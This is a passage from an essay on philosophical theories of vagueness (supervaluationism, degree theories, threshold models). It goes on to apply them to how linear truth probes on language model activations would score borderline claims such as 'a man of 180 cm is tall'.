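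"Not" switches between the two standards, so a man is tolerantly not tall if he isn't strictly tall. The men of 179 and 180 cm are therefore both tall and not tall by the tolerant standard, which is a glut, and neither by the strict standard, which is a gap. These are also the two heights that Anna could not classify on Williamson's account, where her margin for error was one centimetre. But John's line is only where he drew it when he had to, while Williamson's is a fact about the language.

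Cobreros and colleagues call an argument valid if strictly true premises guarantee a tolerantly true conclusion. Every step of the sorites argument is then valid on its own, and the principle that a small difference in height never matters is tolerantly true. But the steps can't all be chained together. If a man of 181 cm is strictly tall, it follows that men of 180 cm and 179 cm are tolerantly tall. It doesn't follow that a man of 178 cm is, because the next step requires a strictly true premise and has only a tolerantly true one.

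Many philosophers think that being able to chain valid steps together is part of what proof means. Cobreros and colleagues reply that people don't chain them when they reason along a sorites series. They also show that their logic agrees with classical logic on every argument that doesn't mention similarity or identity, so it departs from classical logic less than it seems to. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2022) later brought this approach and a theory based on degrees of truth into a common three-valued framework.

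The views give these verdicts on the man of 179 cm:

| View | "Tall" | "Not tall" | "Tall or not tall" | "Tall and not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | true | false |
| Subvaluationism | both | both | true | false |
| Strong Kleene | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| LP | both | both | both | both |
| Strict standard | not true | not true | not true | not true |
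| Tolerant standard | true | true | true | true |

Epistemicism agrees with supervaluationism about the last two columns, so only the simple sentences separate those views.

### Where the gap begins

Higher-order vagueness is a problem for any theory with a gap between true and false. In the three-men example, the gap runs from 177 cm to just under 182 cm. It is true that a man of 182 cm is tall, but a man a millimetre shorter is borderline, so this boundary is as sharp as the one the gap was meant to replace.

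Using "definitely" to soften the sharp line between where a vague word applies and where it doesn't creates another sharp line. Burnett and Sutton (2020) illustrate this in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics* with a row of six individuals. The vague word applies to the first three and not to the last three. To soften the line between the third and the fourth, we can say that the word definitely applies only to the first two and definitely doesn't apply only to the last two. But this creates a sharp line between the second and the third, where "definitely" stops applying. Adding a second "definitely" would soften that line and create yet another.

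Supervaluationists answer that "admissible precisification" is vague too. For example, it may be unclear whether 183 cm is an admissible cut-off for "tall". If it is, "A man of 182 cm is tall" is neither true nor false, and if it isn't, the sentence is true. So it is unclear whether he is a borderline case, which is what higher-order vagueness requires. Fine turns this into a hierarchy in which we choose an exact cut-off, then an admissible set of cut-offs that contains it, then an admissible collection of such sets, and so on, with one level for each order of vagueness.

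Fine saw that if the hierarchy rests on a definite set of cut-offs, we can define a strict kind of truth, truth on all of them, that has a sharp boundary. To avoid that boundary, a supervaluationist has to say that the set itself is vague, so there is no exact fact about what "tall" means. Keefe accepts something like this and describes vague language in language that is also vague. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* argues that her theory fails at this point, however well it handles ordinary borderline cases.

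"Definitely" also weakens the claim that supervaluationism preserves classical logic. If "He is tall" is true, it is true on every precisification, so "He is definitely tall" is also true. The inference from the first to the second is therefore valid, and in classical logic we could conclude that if he is tall, he is definitely tall. But that conditional isn't true of the 179 cm man, because with the cut-off at 177 cm he is tall without being definitely tall. Fine accepted this in 1975, and Williamson later made it one of his main objections to supervaluationism.

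Higher-order vagueness is a problem for any view that sorts claims into a fixed number of categories, so it gives no reason to prefer gaps to gluts, or truth tables to precisifications. The strict-tolerant view faces it too, since Cobreros and colleagues treat "looks the same height" as exact and say that they account only for the first order of vagueness. The supervaluationist reply seems reasonable as long as we don't expect an exact theory of the boundaries between categories.

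### Denying that there is a cut-off

Many people want to say that "young" has no sharp cut-off, but supervaluationists cannot accept this. Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, begins with three claims that all seem right: someone who has lived for one second is young, someone who has lived for three billion seconds (about 95 years) is not, and there is no exact second at which a person is young and one second later is not. These claims are inconsistent in classical logic.

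A series of three people is enough to show how. The first is young, the last is not, and there is no cut-off between neighbours.

1. The middle person is young or not young.
2. So either the middle person is young and the last is not, or the first person is young and the middle one is not.
3. Either way, there is a cut-off between neighbours, which contradicts the assumption.

We can block the argument at step 1 by giving up the principle that everyone is either young or not young. Fine does this in *The Possibility of Vagueness* (2017), where he replaces his earlier supervaluationism with a new theory. Or we can accept step 1 and block step 2, which relies on distributivity, the rule that lets us infer "either A and B, or A and C" from "A, and either B or C". Orthologic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann developed for quantum mechanics in 1936, lacks this rule. Holliday proves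 that the three claims are consistent in both orthologic and Fine's new logic.

In the models behind these proofs, each point is a partial way of using "young", on which some people are young, others are not young, and at least one person between them is undecided. Suppose there are four people, numbered from 0 to 3. On one use, 0 and 1 are young, 2 is undecided and 3 is not young. On another, 0 is young, 1 is undecided, and 2 and 3 are not young. These uses don't contradict each other, because nobody is young on one and not young on the other. But merging them would create a sharp cut-off between 1 and 2, so the model has no merged use. The models therefore drop supervaluationism's assumption that we can always extend a partial use until it is completely exact.

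Holliday assumes that distributivity is not valid in general, because of an earlier argument about the word "might". "It's not raining and it might be raining" seems contradictory, so distributivity would let us infer "It's raining" from "It might be raining" and "Either it's raining or it's not", which is plainly a bad inference. Rejecting distributivity is already enough to block step 2, and Holliday leaves open whether vagueness is a reason to give up "young or not young" as a logical law as well. Giving it up would make the sentence informative, because asserting it would then mean that there is a fact of the matter. Neither principle is valid in a weaker system that Holliday calls fundamental logic.

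### A third region

A language model based on any of these views would represent borderline claims in a separate region from true claims and false ones. An epistemicist model has no such region. It represents "A man of 179 cm is tall" as either true or false, with uncertainty about which, whereas a gap model could assign complete confidence to the claim being neither.

A supervaluationist model would need a range of admissible cut-offs for "tall", but it would not need to assign them probabilities, since none of them is the right one. In the three-men example, the men of 178 cm and 181 cm would have the same status, although more of the admissible cut-offs count the second as tall. An epistemicist would normally have a higher credence that the second man is tall. Negating a borderline claim would leave it in the third region. "Tall or not tall" would be true in a supervaluationist model,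 but would stay in the third region in a model that used strong Kleene tables.

Gaps and gluts could also differ inside a model, even if the philosophical dispute between them is only verbal. A model might have one feature that marks claims as true and a separate one that marks them as false. Both features would then be off for a gap and on for a glut. None of the theories implies that the region for borderline claims lies halfway between the regions for true and false claims. It could just as well lie off the true-false axis.

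## The view that borderline claims are true to a degree

Supervaluationists give "A man of 181 cm is tall" and "A man of 178 cm is tall" the same status if both men are borderline. Degree theorists think the first claim is truer, and give borderline claims values between 0 and 1. *An information-based discussion of borderline cases* finds the idea that truth is a matter of degree as early as 1914, in the work of the British philosopher F. H. Bradley.

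Nicholas Smith, one of the view's main defenders, builds his definition of vagueness on it. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, summarises the definition using the word "bald". The word is vague because, whenever two men have very similar hair, the claims that each is bald are very similar in respect of truth. A hidden boundary would break this rule, since a single hair could separate a true claim from a false one. A gap would also break it, since a single hair at its edge would separate a true claim from one that is neither true nor false. If truth has a continuous range of values, a tiny difference in hair can make a tiny difference in truth.

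### Fuzzy logic and the sorites paradox

Fuzzy logic, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh developed, extends the strong Kleene tables to every value between 0 and 1. Writing [A] for the degree of truth of A, the standard rules are:

[not A] = 1 − [A]

[A and B] = the lower of [A] and [B]

[A or B] = the higher of [A] and [B]

If "Ann is tall" is true to degree 0.7 and "Ann is rich" to degree 0.4, then "Ann is not tall" gets 0.3, "Ann is tall and rich" gets 0.4, and "Ann is tall or rich" gets 0.7.

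For the sorites paradox we also need a rule for "if". A common choice comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. It makes "if A then B" completely true when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise subtracts the drop in truth from 1:

[if A then B] = 1 − ([A] − [B])

Suppose that men of 1,850 mm and over are tall to degree 1, that each millimetre below this costs 0.01, and that men of 1,750 mm and under are tall to degree 0. Of the five hundred "if" premises that lead from 2,000 mm down to 1,500 mm, 400 are completely true. The other 100 are each true to degree 0.99. For example, a man of 1,800 mm is tall to degree 0.50 and a man of 1,799 mm to degree 0.49, so the premise connecting them gets 1 − 0.01. The losses add up as follows:

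| Height | Costly steps so far | "He is tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,850 mm | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,849 mm | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,840 mm | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,800 mm | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1,790 mm | 60 | 0.40 |
| 1,750 mm | 100 | 0.00 |

On the degree theory, unlike epistemicism, none of the premises is false, but 100 of them are true only to degree 0.99. The general claim that a millimetre never matters is also true to degree 0.99, since it is as true as its least true instance. This explains well why people find the general claim so hard to reject.

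A drawback of this explanation is that inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B" can give a conclusion that is less true than either premise. For example, premises true to degrees 0.50 and 0.99 can give a conclusion true only to degree 0.49. The explanation also depends on Łukasiewicz's rule for "if". If we instead read "if A then B" as "not A or B", the premise connecting 1,800 mm and 1,799 mm is true only to degree 0.50, and it is no longer clear why that premise seems so plausible.

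Degrees of truth also seem too exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a degree theorist replaces one sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between claims with a truth value of 0.323483925 and those with a higher one. Mark Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The encyclopedia offers a possible reply. A straight line is a bad model of a circle and a triangle is not much better, but polygons get closer as they gain sides. This is a reasonable defence of degrees as a model, but it doesn't show that "A man of 1,790 mm is tall" really has the value 0.40 rather than 0.41, because a good model can have features that the thing it models lacks.

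### Half-true contradictions

The main objection to fuzzy logic is that it gives some compound sentences implausible degrees of truth. A man of 1,800 mm is tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5, so "He is tall and he is not tall" also gets 0.5. If he is also short to degree 0.5, then "He is tall and short" gets 0.5 too, although being tall rules out being short. Cremers and Kalvelyte describe two lamps whose light has exactly the same wavelength, on the border of red. It seems plainly false that the left lamp is red and the right one is not, but fuzzy logic makes this claim about half true.

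Changing the rule for "and" doesn't help. "He is tall and he is tall" should have the same value as "He is tall", which is 0.5, while "He is tall and he is not tall" should have the value 0. Both parts of each sentence have the value 0.5, so any rule that uses only those values must give both sentences the same value. Multiplying the values gives 0.25 for both. Łukasiewicz's rule for "and", which adds the two values and subtracts 1, gives 0 for both.

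Hedged claims are a problem for the rule for "or". Suppose a man is on the border between tall and average height. We can't confidently say that he is tall, or confidently say that he is of average height, but we can confidently say that he is one or the other. Yet if each part is true to degree 0.5, the rule makes the whole claim true only to degree 0.5 too.

Some degree theorists accept these results, and they can point to experiments in which people partly agree that a borderline man is "tall and not tall". MacFarlane suggests that the sentence about the lamps sounds bad because it can never be very true, which makes it a poor thing to assert. But "tall and not tall" can never be more than half true either, so this doesn't explain why people would tolerate one sentence and reject the other.

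Cremers and Kalvelyte tested the rules for "and" on 295 people recruited online. Each person saw measurements for eight items, such as the heights of eight students, used sliders to rate how well an adjective applied to each item, and then rated sentences about several items at once. For someone who rated student A's tallness at 0.8 and student B's at 0.6, the minimum rule predicts 0.6 for "Students A and B are tall", multiplication predicts 0.48 and Łukasiewicz's rule predicts 0.4. All three did about equally well on simple pairs, but the minimum rule was the best predictor overall. On some sentences, including those that joined three items, the other two were less accurate than guessing 0.5 every time.

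This is good evidence for the minimum rule but not for degrees of truth, because Cremers and Kalvelyte proved that a single unknown threshold makes the same predictions. Two students are both above the threshold exactly when the shorter one is, so the probability that both are tall is the lower of the two probabilities. A sentence that combines unrelated adjectives, such as "Ann is tall and rich", could distinguish the theories. If both parts have the value 0.5, the minimum rule gives 0.5, while two independent unknown thresholds give 0.25. Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy concept combination*, tested rules of this kind on combined concepts. According to Cremers and Kalvelyte, none was a good model of how people judge whether something is a "blue vase" from how blue it is and how much of a vase it is.

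### Edgington's verities

Dorothy Edgington keeps the degrees but drops the idea that we can calculate a compound's value from the values of its parts alone. Her degrees, which she calls verities, measure closeness to clear truth, and they combine in the same way as probabilities. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains the theory using two borderline tall men, Tim and the slightly shorter Tek. The central notion is conditional verity, the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. The rule for "and" is then:

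verity of "A and B" = verity of A × verity of B given A

Suppose Tim is 1,800 mm and Tek is 1,790 mm, with verities of 0.50 and 0.40 for "tall". If we count Tek as tall, we have to count Tim as tall too, so "Tim is tall" given "Tek is tall" has the value 1. "Tek is tall and Tim is tall" therefore gets 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, and "Tek is tall and Tim is not tall" gets 0.40 × 0 = 0. The minimum rule would give both sentences 0.40.

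The other problem sentences also get the right values. If we count a man as tall, we can't also count him as short or as not tall, so "tall and short" and "tall and not tall" both get 0. The hedge "tall or of average height" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because the two parts exclude each other.

Edgington's answer to the sorites paradox comes from the logic of uncertain belief. A careful author may believe every sentence in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake, because hundreds of small doubts can add up to a large one. Ernest Adams proved that the conclusion of a valid argument falls short of certainty by no more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Ten premises with a probability of 0.9 can therefore lead to a conclusion with a probability of 0. Edgington shows that the same limit applies to verities. Each sorites premise can be written as "It is not the case that a man of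 n mm is tall and a man of n − 1 mm is not." One hundred of these premises each have a verity of 0.99, so their shortfalls add up to 1 and the conclusion can be completely false. The argument remains valid, and we don't have to give up any classical rule of inference.

Keefe's main objection is that this works only for the long version of the paradox. The short version has a single general premise, that a tiny difference in height never matters. On Edgington's theory this premise has a verity of 0, because we must draw the line somewhere, and wherever we draw it there is an exception. So we can't explain why the premise seems true by saying that it is nearly true. Edgington replies that the long version is more basic and that we should understand the general claim through its instances. But Keefe points out that we have never considered most of the instances. We accept them because we think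 a hundredth of an inch is too small to matter, and this is a reason to accept the general claim itself.

Keefe seems to be right about this. Plain fuzzy logic handles the general premise better, giving it a value of 0.99, but Edgington's theory handles contradictions much better. On balance this seems to favour Edgington, since there are several ways to explain why people accept a false generalisation, but a half-true "tall and short" is hard to explain away.

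It is unclear whether verities are degrees of truth. Edgington says they are not new truth values, and suggests that her theory and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values* argues that they do compete, because classical semantics is incompatible with plausible principles about how the two are related. Keefe asks why the sorites conclusion should be false if what decreases along the series isn't truth.

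### Degrees from distances

Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Igor Douven, Lieven Decock and their colleagues offer an explanation based on the theory of conceptual spaces, which is associated with Peter Gärdenfors. The theory represents concepts as regions of a space in which similar things lie close together. The space for colours has several dimensions, while one may be enough for "tall".

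In the simplest version, every concept has one best example, or prototype, and everything belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. This gives sharp boundaries. If the prototype of a short man is 170 cm and that of a tall man is 190 cm, the boundary is at 180 cm. Douven and Decock describe making room for vagueness in this picture as far from straightforward. They do so by allowing a concept to have many equally good prototypes. Each way of choosing one prototype for every concept gives its own boundaries, and borderline cases are those that fall under different concepts depending on the choice.

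In *What is Graded Membership?*, Decock and Douven define the degree to which something belongs to a concept as the proportion of choices of typical cases that place it there. Suppose that typical short men are anywhere from 165 to 175 cm and typical tall men from 185 to 195 cm. For each choice of one short and one tall height, the boundary is halfway between them, somewhere from 175 to 185 cm. Many pairs put it near 180 cm, but only a few put it near 175 or 185 cm. If every pair counts equally, a man of 179 cm is tall to degree 0.32, a man of 180 cm to degree 0.50 and a man of 184 cm to degree 0.98.

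Each choice of prototypes works much like a precisification. Supervaluationists ask only whether a claim is true on all of these choices, while Decock and Douven (2017) measure the proportion on which it is true. These proportions obey the rules of probability, and no single choice makes a man both tall and short. Decock and Douven therefore argue that Edgington's verities may derive from how our concepts relate to each other.

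The account needs a set of typical cases, which are easier to find for "blue" than for "tall". *Typicality and graded membership in dimensional adjectives* (2018) applies the account to pairs such as "short" and "tall" or "cheap" and "expensive". According to the study, such words can describe an indefinite variety of things, and their scales have no upper limit to serve as a reference point. A man of 210 cm is more clearly tall than a man of 190 cm, but he is not a more typical tall man.

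### Smooth curves without degrees of truth

A smooth curve can also come from yes-or-no judgments. In 1907 the French mathematician Émile Borel applied the statistics of measurement errors to the question of how many grains of wheat make a heap. *Borel on the Heap* describes his approach as hostile to epistemicism, because he used the fluctuations in people's answers to argue against a sharp boundary.

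The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a modern version for "tall". A speaker calls a man tall if his height h is above a threshold t, but t varies from speaker to speaker or from one occasion to the next. Suppose that t follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a speaker calls the man tall is the probability that t falls below his height:

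P("tall") = P(t ≤ h) = Φ((h − 180) / 5)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from the mean. For a man of 185 cm, z is 1 and the probability is 0.84.

| Height | z | P("tall") |
|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | −2 | 0.02 |
| 175 cm | −1 | 0.16 |
| 179 cm | −0.2 | 0.42 |
| 180 cm | 0 | 0.50 |
| 181 cm | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 185 cm | 1 | 0.84 |
| 190 cm | 2 | 0.98 |

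The curve is S-shaped because most speakers' thresholds lie near 180 cm. An extra centimetre there passes many of them and adds about 0.08 to the probability, while an extra centimetre at 190 cm adds less than 0.01. Each speaker may have a sharp threshold, and the curve may be smooth only because it averages over speakers.

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman (2017) use an uncertain threshold to explain how vague words can be informative. In their model, a listener who hears "John is tall" estimates both John's height and the threshold the speaker has in mind. The listener settles on a threshold somewhere in the middle, because a very low one would make the remark true of almost everyone, and so not worth making, while a very high one would make it almost never true. Suppose the listener thinks John is equally likely to be 170, 180 or 190 cm. With the probabilities in the table, hearing that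 he is tall changes the chances to about 2%, 33% and 65%. Hearing that he is "taller than 173 cm" would rule out 170 cm and leave the other two equally likely.

Paul Égré (2017) proposes that the variation is in how people represent height. A person has a threshold of, say, 180 cm but perceives the man's height with random error. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the probability of calling him tall is again Φ((h − 180) / 5), so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the threshold or the perceived height is varying. If both vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 cm, the curve is still the same, because 3² + 4² = 5².

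Giving people the exact height in figures may not remove the error. Égré cites evidence that people compare two digits more slowly and less accurately when the numbers are close, which suggests they also represent written numbers as approximate magnitudes. His model treats "clearly tall" as "tall" with a stricter threshold. If that threshold is 187 cm, a man of 185 cm has a 0.84 probability of counting as tall but only a 0.34 probability of counting as clearly tall.

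However, variable use alone does not make a word vague. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) give the example of someone who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half. The choice of word is random, but both words are exact and a square is a clear case of each. They argue that "tall" is vague because its meaning contains a threshold that the language leaves open.

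### Degree of truth and credence

A claim's degree of truth is different from a person's credence in it, even when the two have the same value. In the sorites example above, a man of 179 cm is tall to degree 0.4, and an epistemicist who thinks the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 175 and 185 cm also has a credence of 0.4 that he is tall. The epistemicist is unsure whether the claim is true, but the degree theorist can be certain that it is true to degree 0.4.

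A degree of truth is different from a credence. Suppose one man is standing against a ruler that reads 180 cm. Another is behind a door, and we know only that he is either 170 or 190 cm tall, with equal chances. On the degree theory, "He is tall" is half true of the first man, and we know this. The sentence is either completely true or completely false of the second man, and our credence that it is true is 0.5. Opening the door would tell us which it is, but the sentence would still be half true of the first man.

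People often have both kinds of doubt at once. In Schiffer's example, Donald is borderline old and borderline bald (say, to degree 0.5 each), and our confidence that he is both should be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds a precise claim, that Donald has an even number of hairs, which should lower our confidence. A fuzzy logician can handle this by combining degrees of truth with probabilities. The conjunction of all three claims is true to degree 0.5 if the number of hairs is even and false if it is odd. If even and odd are equally likely, its expected degree of truth is 0.25.

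A language model that represented both a claim's degree of truth and its own confidence would need two quantities for each claim. For the man against the ruler, it would represent a middling degree of truth with high confidence. For the man behind the door, it would represent equal chances of a very high and a very low degree of truth. If it stored only the average degree, it would store 0.5 for both men and fail to distinguish the two cases.

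### Vagueness as uncertainty that no data could remove

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, has argued that a general theory of reasoning should include degrees of truth. He criticizes Bayesianism, in which an ideal reasoner assigns a credence to every claim, assuming that each is either true or false. Ngo thinks many useful claims fall between true and false. "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true even though it is strictly false. If a refrigerator contains only an aubergine, "There is water in the refrigerator" is true in some sense, but not in the sense that matters to a thirsty person.

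Ngo is mainly interested in whole models of the world, and he thinks degrees of truth suit them better than they suit single sentences. Newton's mechanics, for example, is less true than general relativity and much truer than Aristotle's, though none of the three is exactly right. He concedes that he can't define what it would mean for a claim to be 70% true, and he has since called most formal theories of fuzzy truth not very useful.

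John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that "large" has different interpretations in different contexts, and a single degree of truth leaves out what we most want to know, which interpretation the speaker means. The error in "500 metres" is a distance, so we should measure it in metres, not in units of truth. Wentworth would treat the meaning of a vague sentence as an unknown variable. The words, the conversation and the speaker's intentions are evidence about that meaning, but a Bayesian reasoner may remain uncertain about it even after learning the complete physical state of the world.

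Ngo objects that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Suppose we express the vagueness of "The Earth is a sphere" as a credence of at least 0.8. Every point on a sphere is equally far from its centre, so we should be at least as confident that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre. But that is clearly false, since the Earth has mountains.

This argument is weaker than it looks. "The Earth is a sphere" is plausible only if "sphere" means something roughly spherical, and the points on a roughly spherical object needn't all be equally far from its centre. Wentworth can reply that the meaning of "sphere" changes halfway through the argument. It is harder for him to say what the remaining uncertainty is about. An epistemicist can say it is about where a hidden boundary lies. Without such a boundary, a reasoner who knows every physical fact has nothing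 left to be right or wrong about. Wentworth's number then starts to resemble one of Edgington's verities, which also obey the rules of probability and don't change when all the facts are known.

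## What a probe's score can show about a borderline claim

A probe score of 0.5 for "A man of 180 cm is tall" doesn't by itself favour any of three accounts of vagueness. We would expect that score if the model represents the claim as half true. We would also expect it if the model represents "tall" as having a hidden boundary and assigns about equal probability to 180 cm falling on either side. A model with a separate category for borderline claims could also give 0.5.

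### Three toy models with nearly the same scores

We can build a toy language model for each of the three accounts, where each activation is two numbers, (x, y). In all three models, plainly true statements have the activation (1, 0) and plainly false ones have (0, 0).

A difference-in-means probe for these statements has the weights w = (1, 0), so its score depends only on x. The scores are easier to read if we shift them so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses this scale to compare models before and after training them to play historical figures. On this scale, a toy activation's score is x, and the line between "true" and "false" is at 0.5.

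The toy models differ in how they represent "A man of h cm is tall":

- In the boundary model, x is a credence. The model treats "tall" as having one exact cut-off, and its credence about where that cut-off lies follows a bell curve with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The value of y is always 0.
- In the degree model, x is a degree of truth, which rises evenly from 0 at 170 cm to 1 at 190 cm. Again, y is always 0.
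- In the gap model, borderline claims have a place of their own at (0.5, 1). Since it is unclear where the borderline cases begin, the activation moves steadily from (0, 0) at 170 cm to (0.5, 1) at 180 cm, and then to (1, 0) at 190 cm.

| Height | Boundary model: score | Degree model: score | Gap model: score | Gap model: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 175 cm | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
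| 180 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 185 cm | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 190 cm | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The differences at 175 and 185 cm don't help, because they come from the choice of a bell curve for the boundary model's cut-offs. If every cut-off from 170 to 190 cm were equally likely, all three models would have the same scores. Only y distinguishes the gap model from the other two, and the probe's weight on y is zero.

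Even the gap model's middling score is an assumption. If the model stored borderline claims at (0.2, 1), the claim about the man of 180 cm would score 0.2. That score would not show that the model treats the claim as mostly false.

### Where the smooth curve and the cut-off come from

A linear probe's score changes smoothly whenever the activations do. If the activations for "180 cm" and "181 cm" are close together, their scores must be close too, even if later layers turn the small difference into a "no" for one and a "yes" for the other.

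The smooth curve may reflect height rather than whether the man counts as tall. If a model stores height in one part of its activations and the probe gives that part a small positive weight, scores will rise with height regardless of how the model represents "tall". A researcher could check for this by running the same heights through "A man of h cm is short" and "A man of h cm has a birthday". If the probe tracks truth, scores should fall with height for the first sentence and stay flat for the second.

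The cut-off is also guaranteed in advance. The activations where a linear score is zero form a flat surface, which *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) uses to divide correct statements from incorrect ones. If the claim that a man is tall scores above zero at 210 cm and below zero at 150 cm, two neighbouring heights in between must fall on opposite sides of the surface. Classical logic leads to a sharp boundary for "tall" by the same reasoning, but here the boundary is a property of the probe.

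Where the cut-off falls depends partly on the constant b. If we lower the dividing line in the degree model from 0.5 to 0.4, the cut-off moves from 180 to 178 cm, although nothing in the language model has changed. Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting shifts the level of a probe's scores, so they report differences between scores rather than the scores themselves. An experimenter who adds a chat template could therefore accidentally move the apparent boundary of "tall".

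The steepness of the curve is just as easy to change. Multiplying all the probe's weights by a constant k makes the output of the sigmoid function rise more sharply. In the degree model, the men of 179 and 181 cm have x values of 0.45 and 0.55:

| k | σ(k(x − 0.5)) at 179 cm | σ(k(x − 0.5)) at 181 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the same activations, a probe's probabilities can rise gradually or jump suddenly, depending on the size of its weights. Logistic regression fits the weights to the training labels, and when the true and false statements separate cleanly, the weights keep growing unless the researcher adds a penalty for large ones. The raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, are therefore better for checking whether a model's treatment of "tall" has a sudden step.

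Contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth directions without labels, would be an especially bad choice for borderline claims. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1, and it penalises scores near 0.5. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe giving 0.6 and 0.4 can always do better on this training objective by giving 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's confidence. The objective therefore pushes the probe away from middling scores, and it also assumes a particular account of negation.

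### When 0.5 means that the probe has failed

A middling score may also be uninformative. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate true from false in that part of the activation space. Many probes measure distance from a dividing surface. A sigmoid converts that distance into a number that looks like a probability, but it doesn't ensure that about half of the claims scoring 0.5 are true.

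For ordinary facts, a researcher can test whether a probe's scores work as probabilities by collecting many claims that score about 0.7 and checking whether about 70% of them are true. Running the same test on borderline claims would require first deciding whether they are true, which is the question in dispute.

The training data don't determine how a probe should score borderline claims, because researchers leave out claims that are hard to label. Levinstein and Herrmann, who give "France is hexagonal" as one example of such a claim, warn that a probe may then learn a property that coincides with truth only on the remaining statements, such as "true or ambiguous" or "true and can be easily verified online". A probe that learned the first property would score a borderline claim near 1 if the claim counts as ambiguous, while a probe that learned the second would score it near 0 because no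 search can verify it.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) takes its labels from the model's own answers. This would allow borderline claims into the training data, but the model must answer "Yes" or "No", so their labels would still be binary. If the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a 180 cm person is tall and "No" for a 179 cm person, the labels would give the probe a sharp boundary to learn, whether or not the model represents "tall" as having one.

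### Four tests

Researchers could distinguish between the toy models by removing the truth direction from the activations and training a second probe to tell borderline claims from clear ones. But this probe may detect any kind of uncertainty, so they would have to show that its signal differs from a signal for ignorance. Suppose a club has an exact minimum height that the language model has no information about. "A man of 180 cm is tall enough to join the club" then has the structure that epistemicists attribute to "A man of 180 cm is tall". The boundary model should represent the two claims alike. The gap model should mark only the claim that the man is tall as borderline. The degree model could represent uncertainty about the club claim but assign probability 1 to the man being tall to degree 0.5.

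The club is a better comparison than a man whose height nobody has measured, because a model might represent ignorance of a boundary differently from ignorance of a height.

An off-axis signal could also appear if degrees of truth lay along an arc from false to true. Half-true claims would then be off the straight line between the two without forming a third category. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) conclude that a straight direction is often too simple a description of a concept. On an arc, claims about borderline men from 177 to 183 cm should still lie in order of height, whereas a model with a single "borderline" category would place them close together. My toy gap model would be hard to distinguish from an arc because its edges are gradual.

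Compound sentences give a second test. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Égré and Dietrich, 2026) treats supervaluationism as one way of combining the verdicts of different precisifications, and compares it with epistemicism, subvaluationism and three-valued logics. This suggests testing sentences whose scores depend on how the verdicts are combined. For the man of 180 cm, "not tall" scores 0.5 in all three toy models, so negation alone does little to distinguish them. "Tall and not tall" should score 0 in the boundary model but 0.5 in a degree model that uses the minimum rule. Along the whole series, the degree model's score for this sentence should rise from 0 at 170 cm to 0.5 at 180 cm and fall back to 0 at 190 cm.

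This test doesn't separate every theory. Edgington's degrees and supervaluationism also make "tall and not tall" plainly false, while a gap model with strong Kleene tables makes it borderline. But combining the test with the off-axis signal separates all five possibilities.

A single probe can give gaps and gluts the same score. If a model has separate features for truth and falsity, t and f, and the probe's score is 0.5 + (t − f)/2, the score is 0.5 whether both features are 0 (a gap) or both are 1 (a glut). Separate probes for t and f would distinguish them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train separate probes for true, false and neither, but their "neither" statements are about invented things rather than vague claims.

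A probe's scores on borderline claims can be interpreted only if it handles negated and compound sentences about clear cases. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested six probes on negated statements, five did worse than chance. The probes still performed poorly after negations on another topic and the positive versions of the test statements were added to the training data. A probe should therefore first score "A man of 150 cm is not tall" as true and "A man of 150 cm is tall and not tall" as false. If it fails, its scores for sentences about a man of 180 cm are not evidence of how the model represents borderline cases.

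The shape of the raw curve is less decisive, since a single smooth rise fits all three toy models. A long flat stretch in the middle would favour a gap model. For example, a gap model with abrupt edges at 175 and 185 cm would score 0 below 175 cm, 0.5 between the edges and 1 above 185 cm. The exact claim "A man of h cm is taller than 180 cm" provides a reference, because it shows how the same probe scores a claim with a known cut-off. Researchers should also plot each wording separately, because averaging can make abrupt jumps look gradual. If the score jumps at 177 cm in one wording, 180 cm in another and 183 cm in a third, the average will climb in smaller steps.

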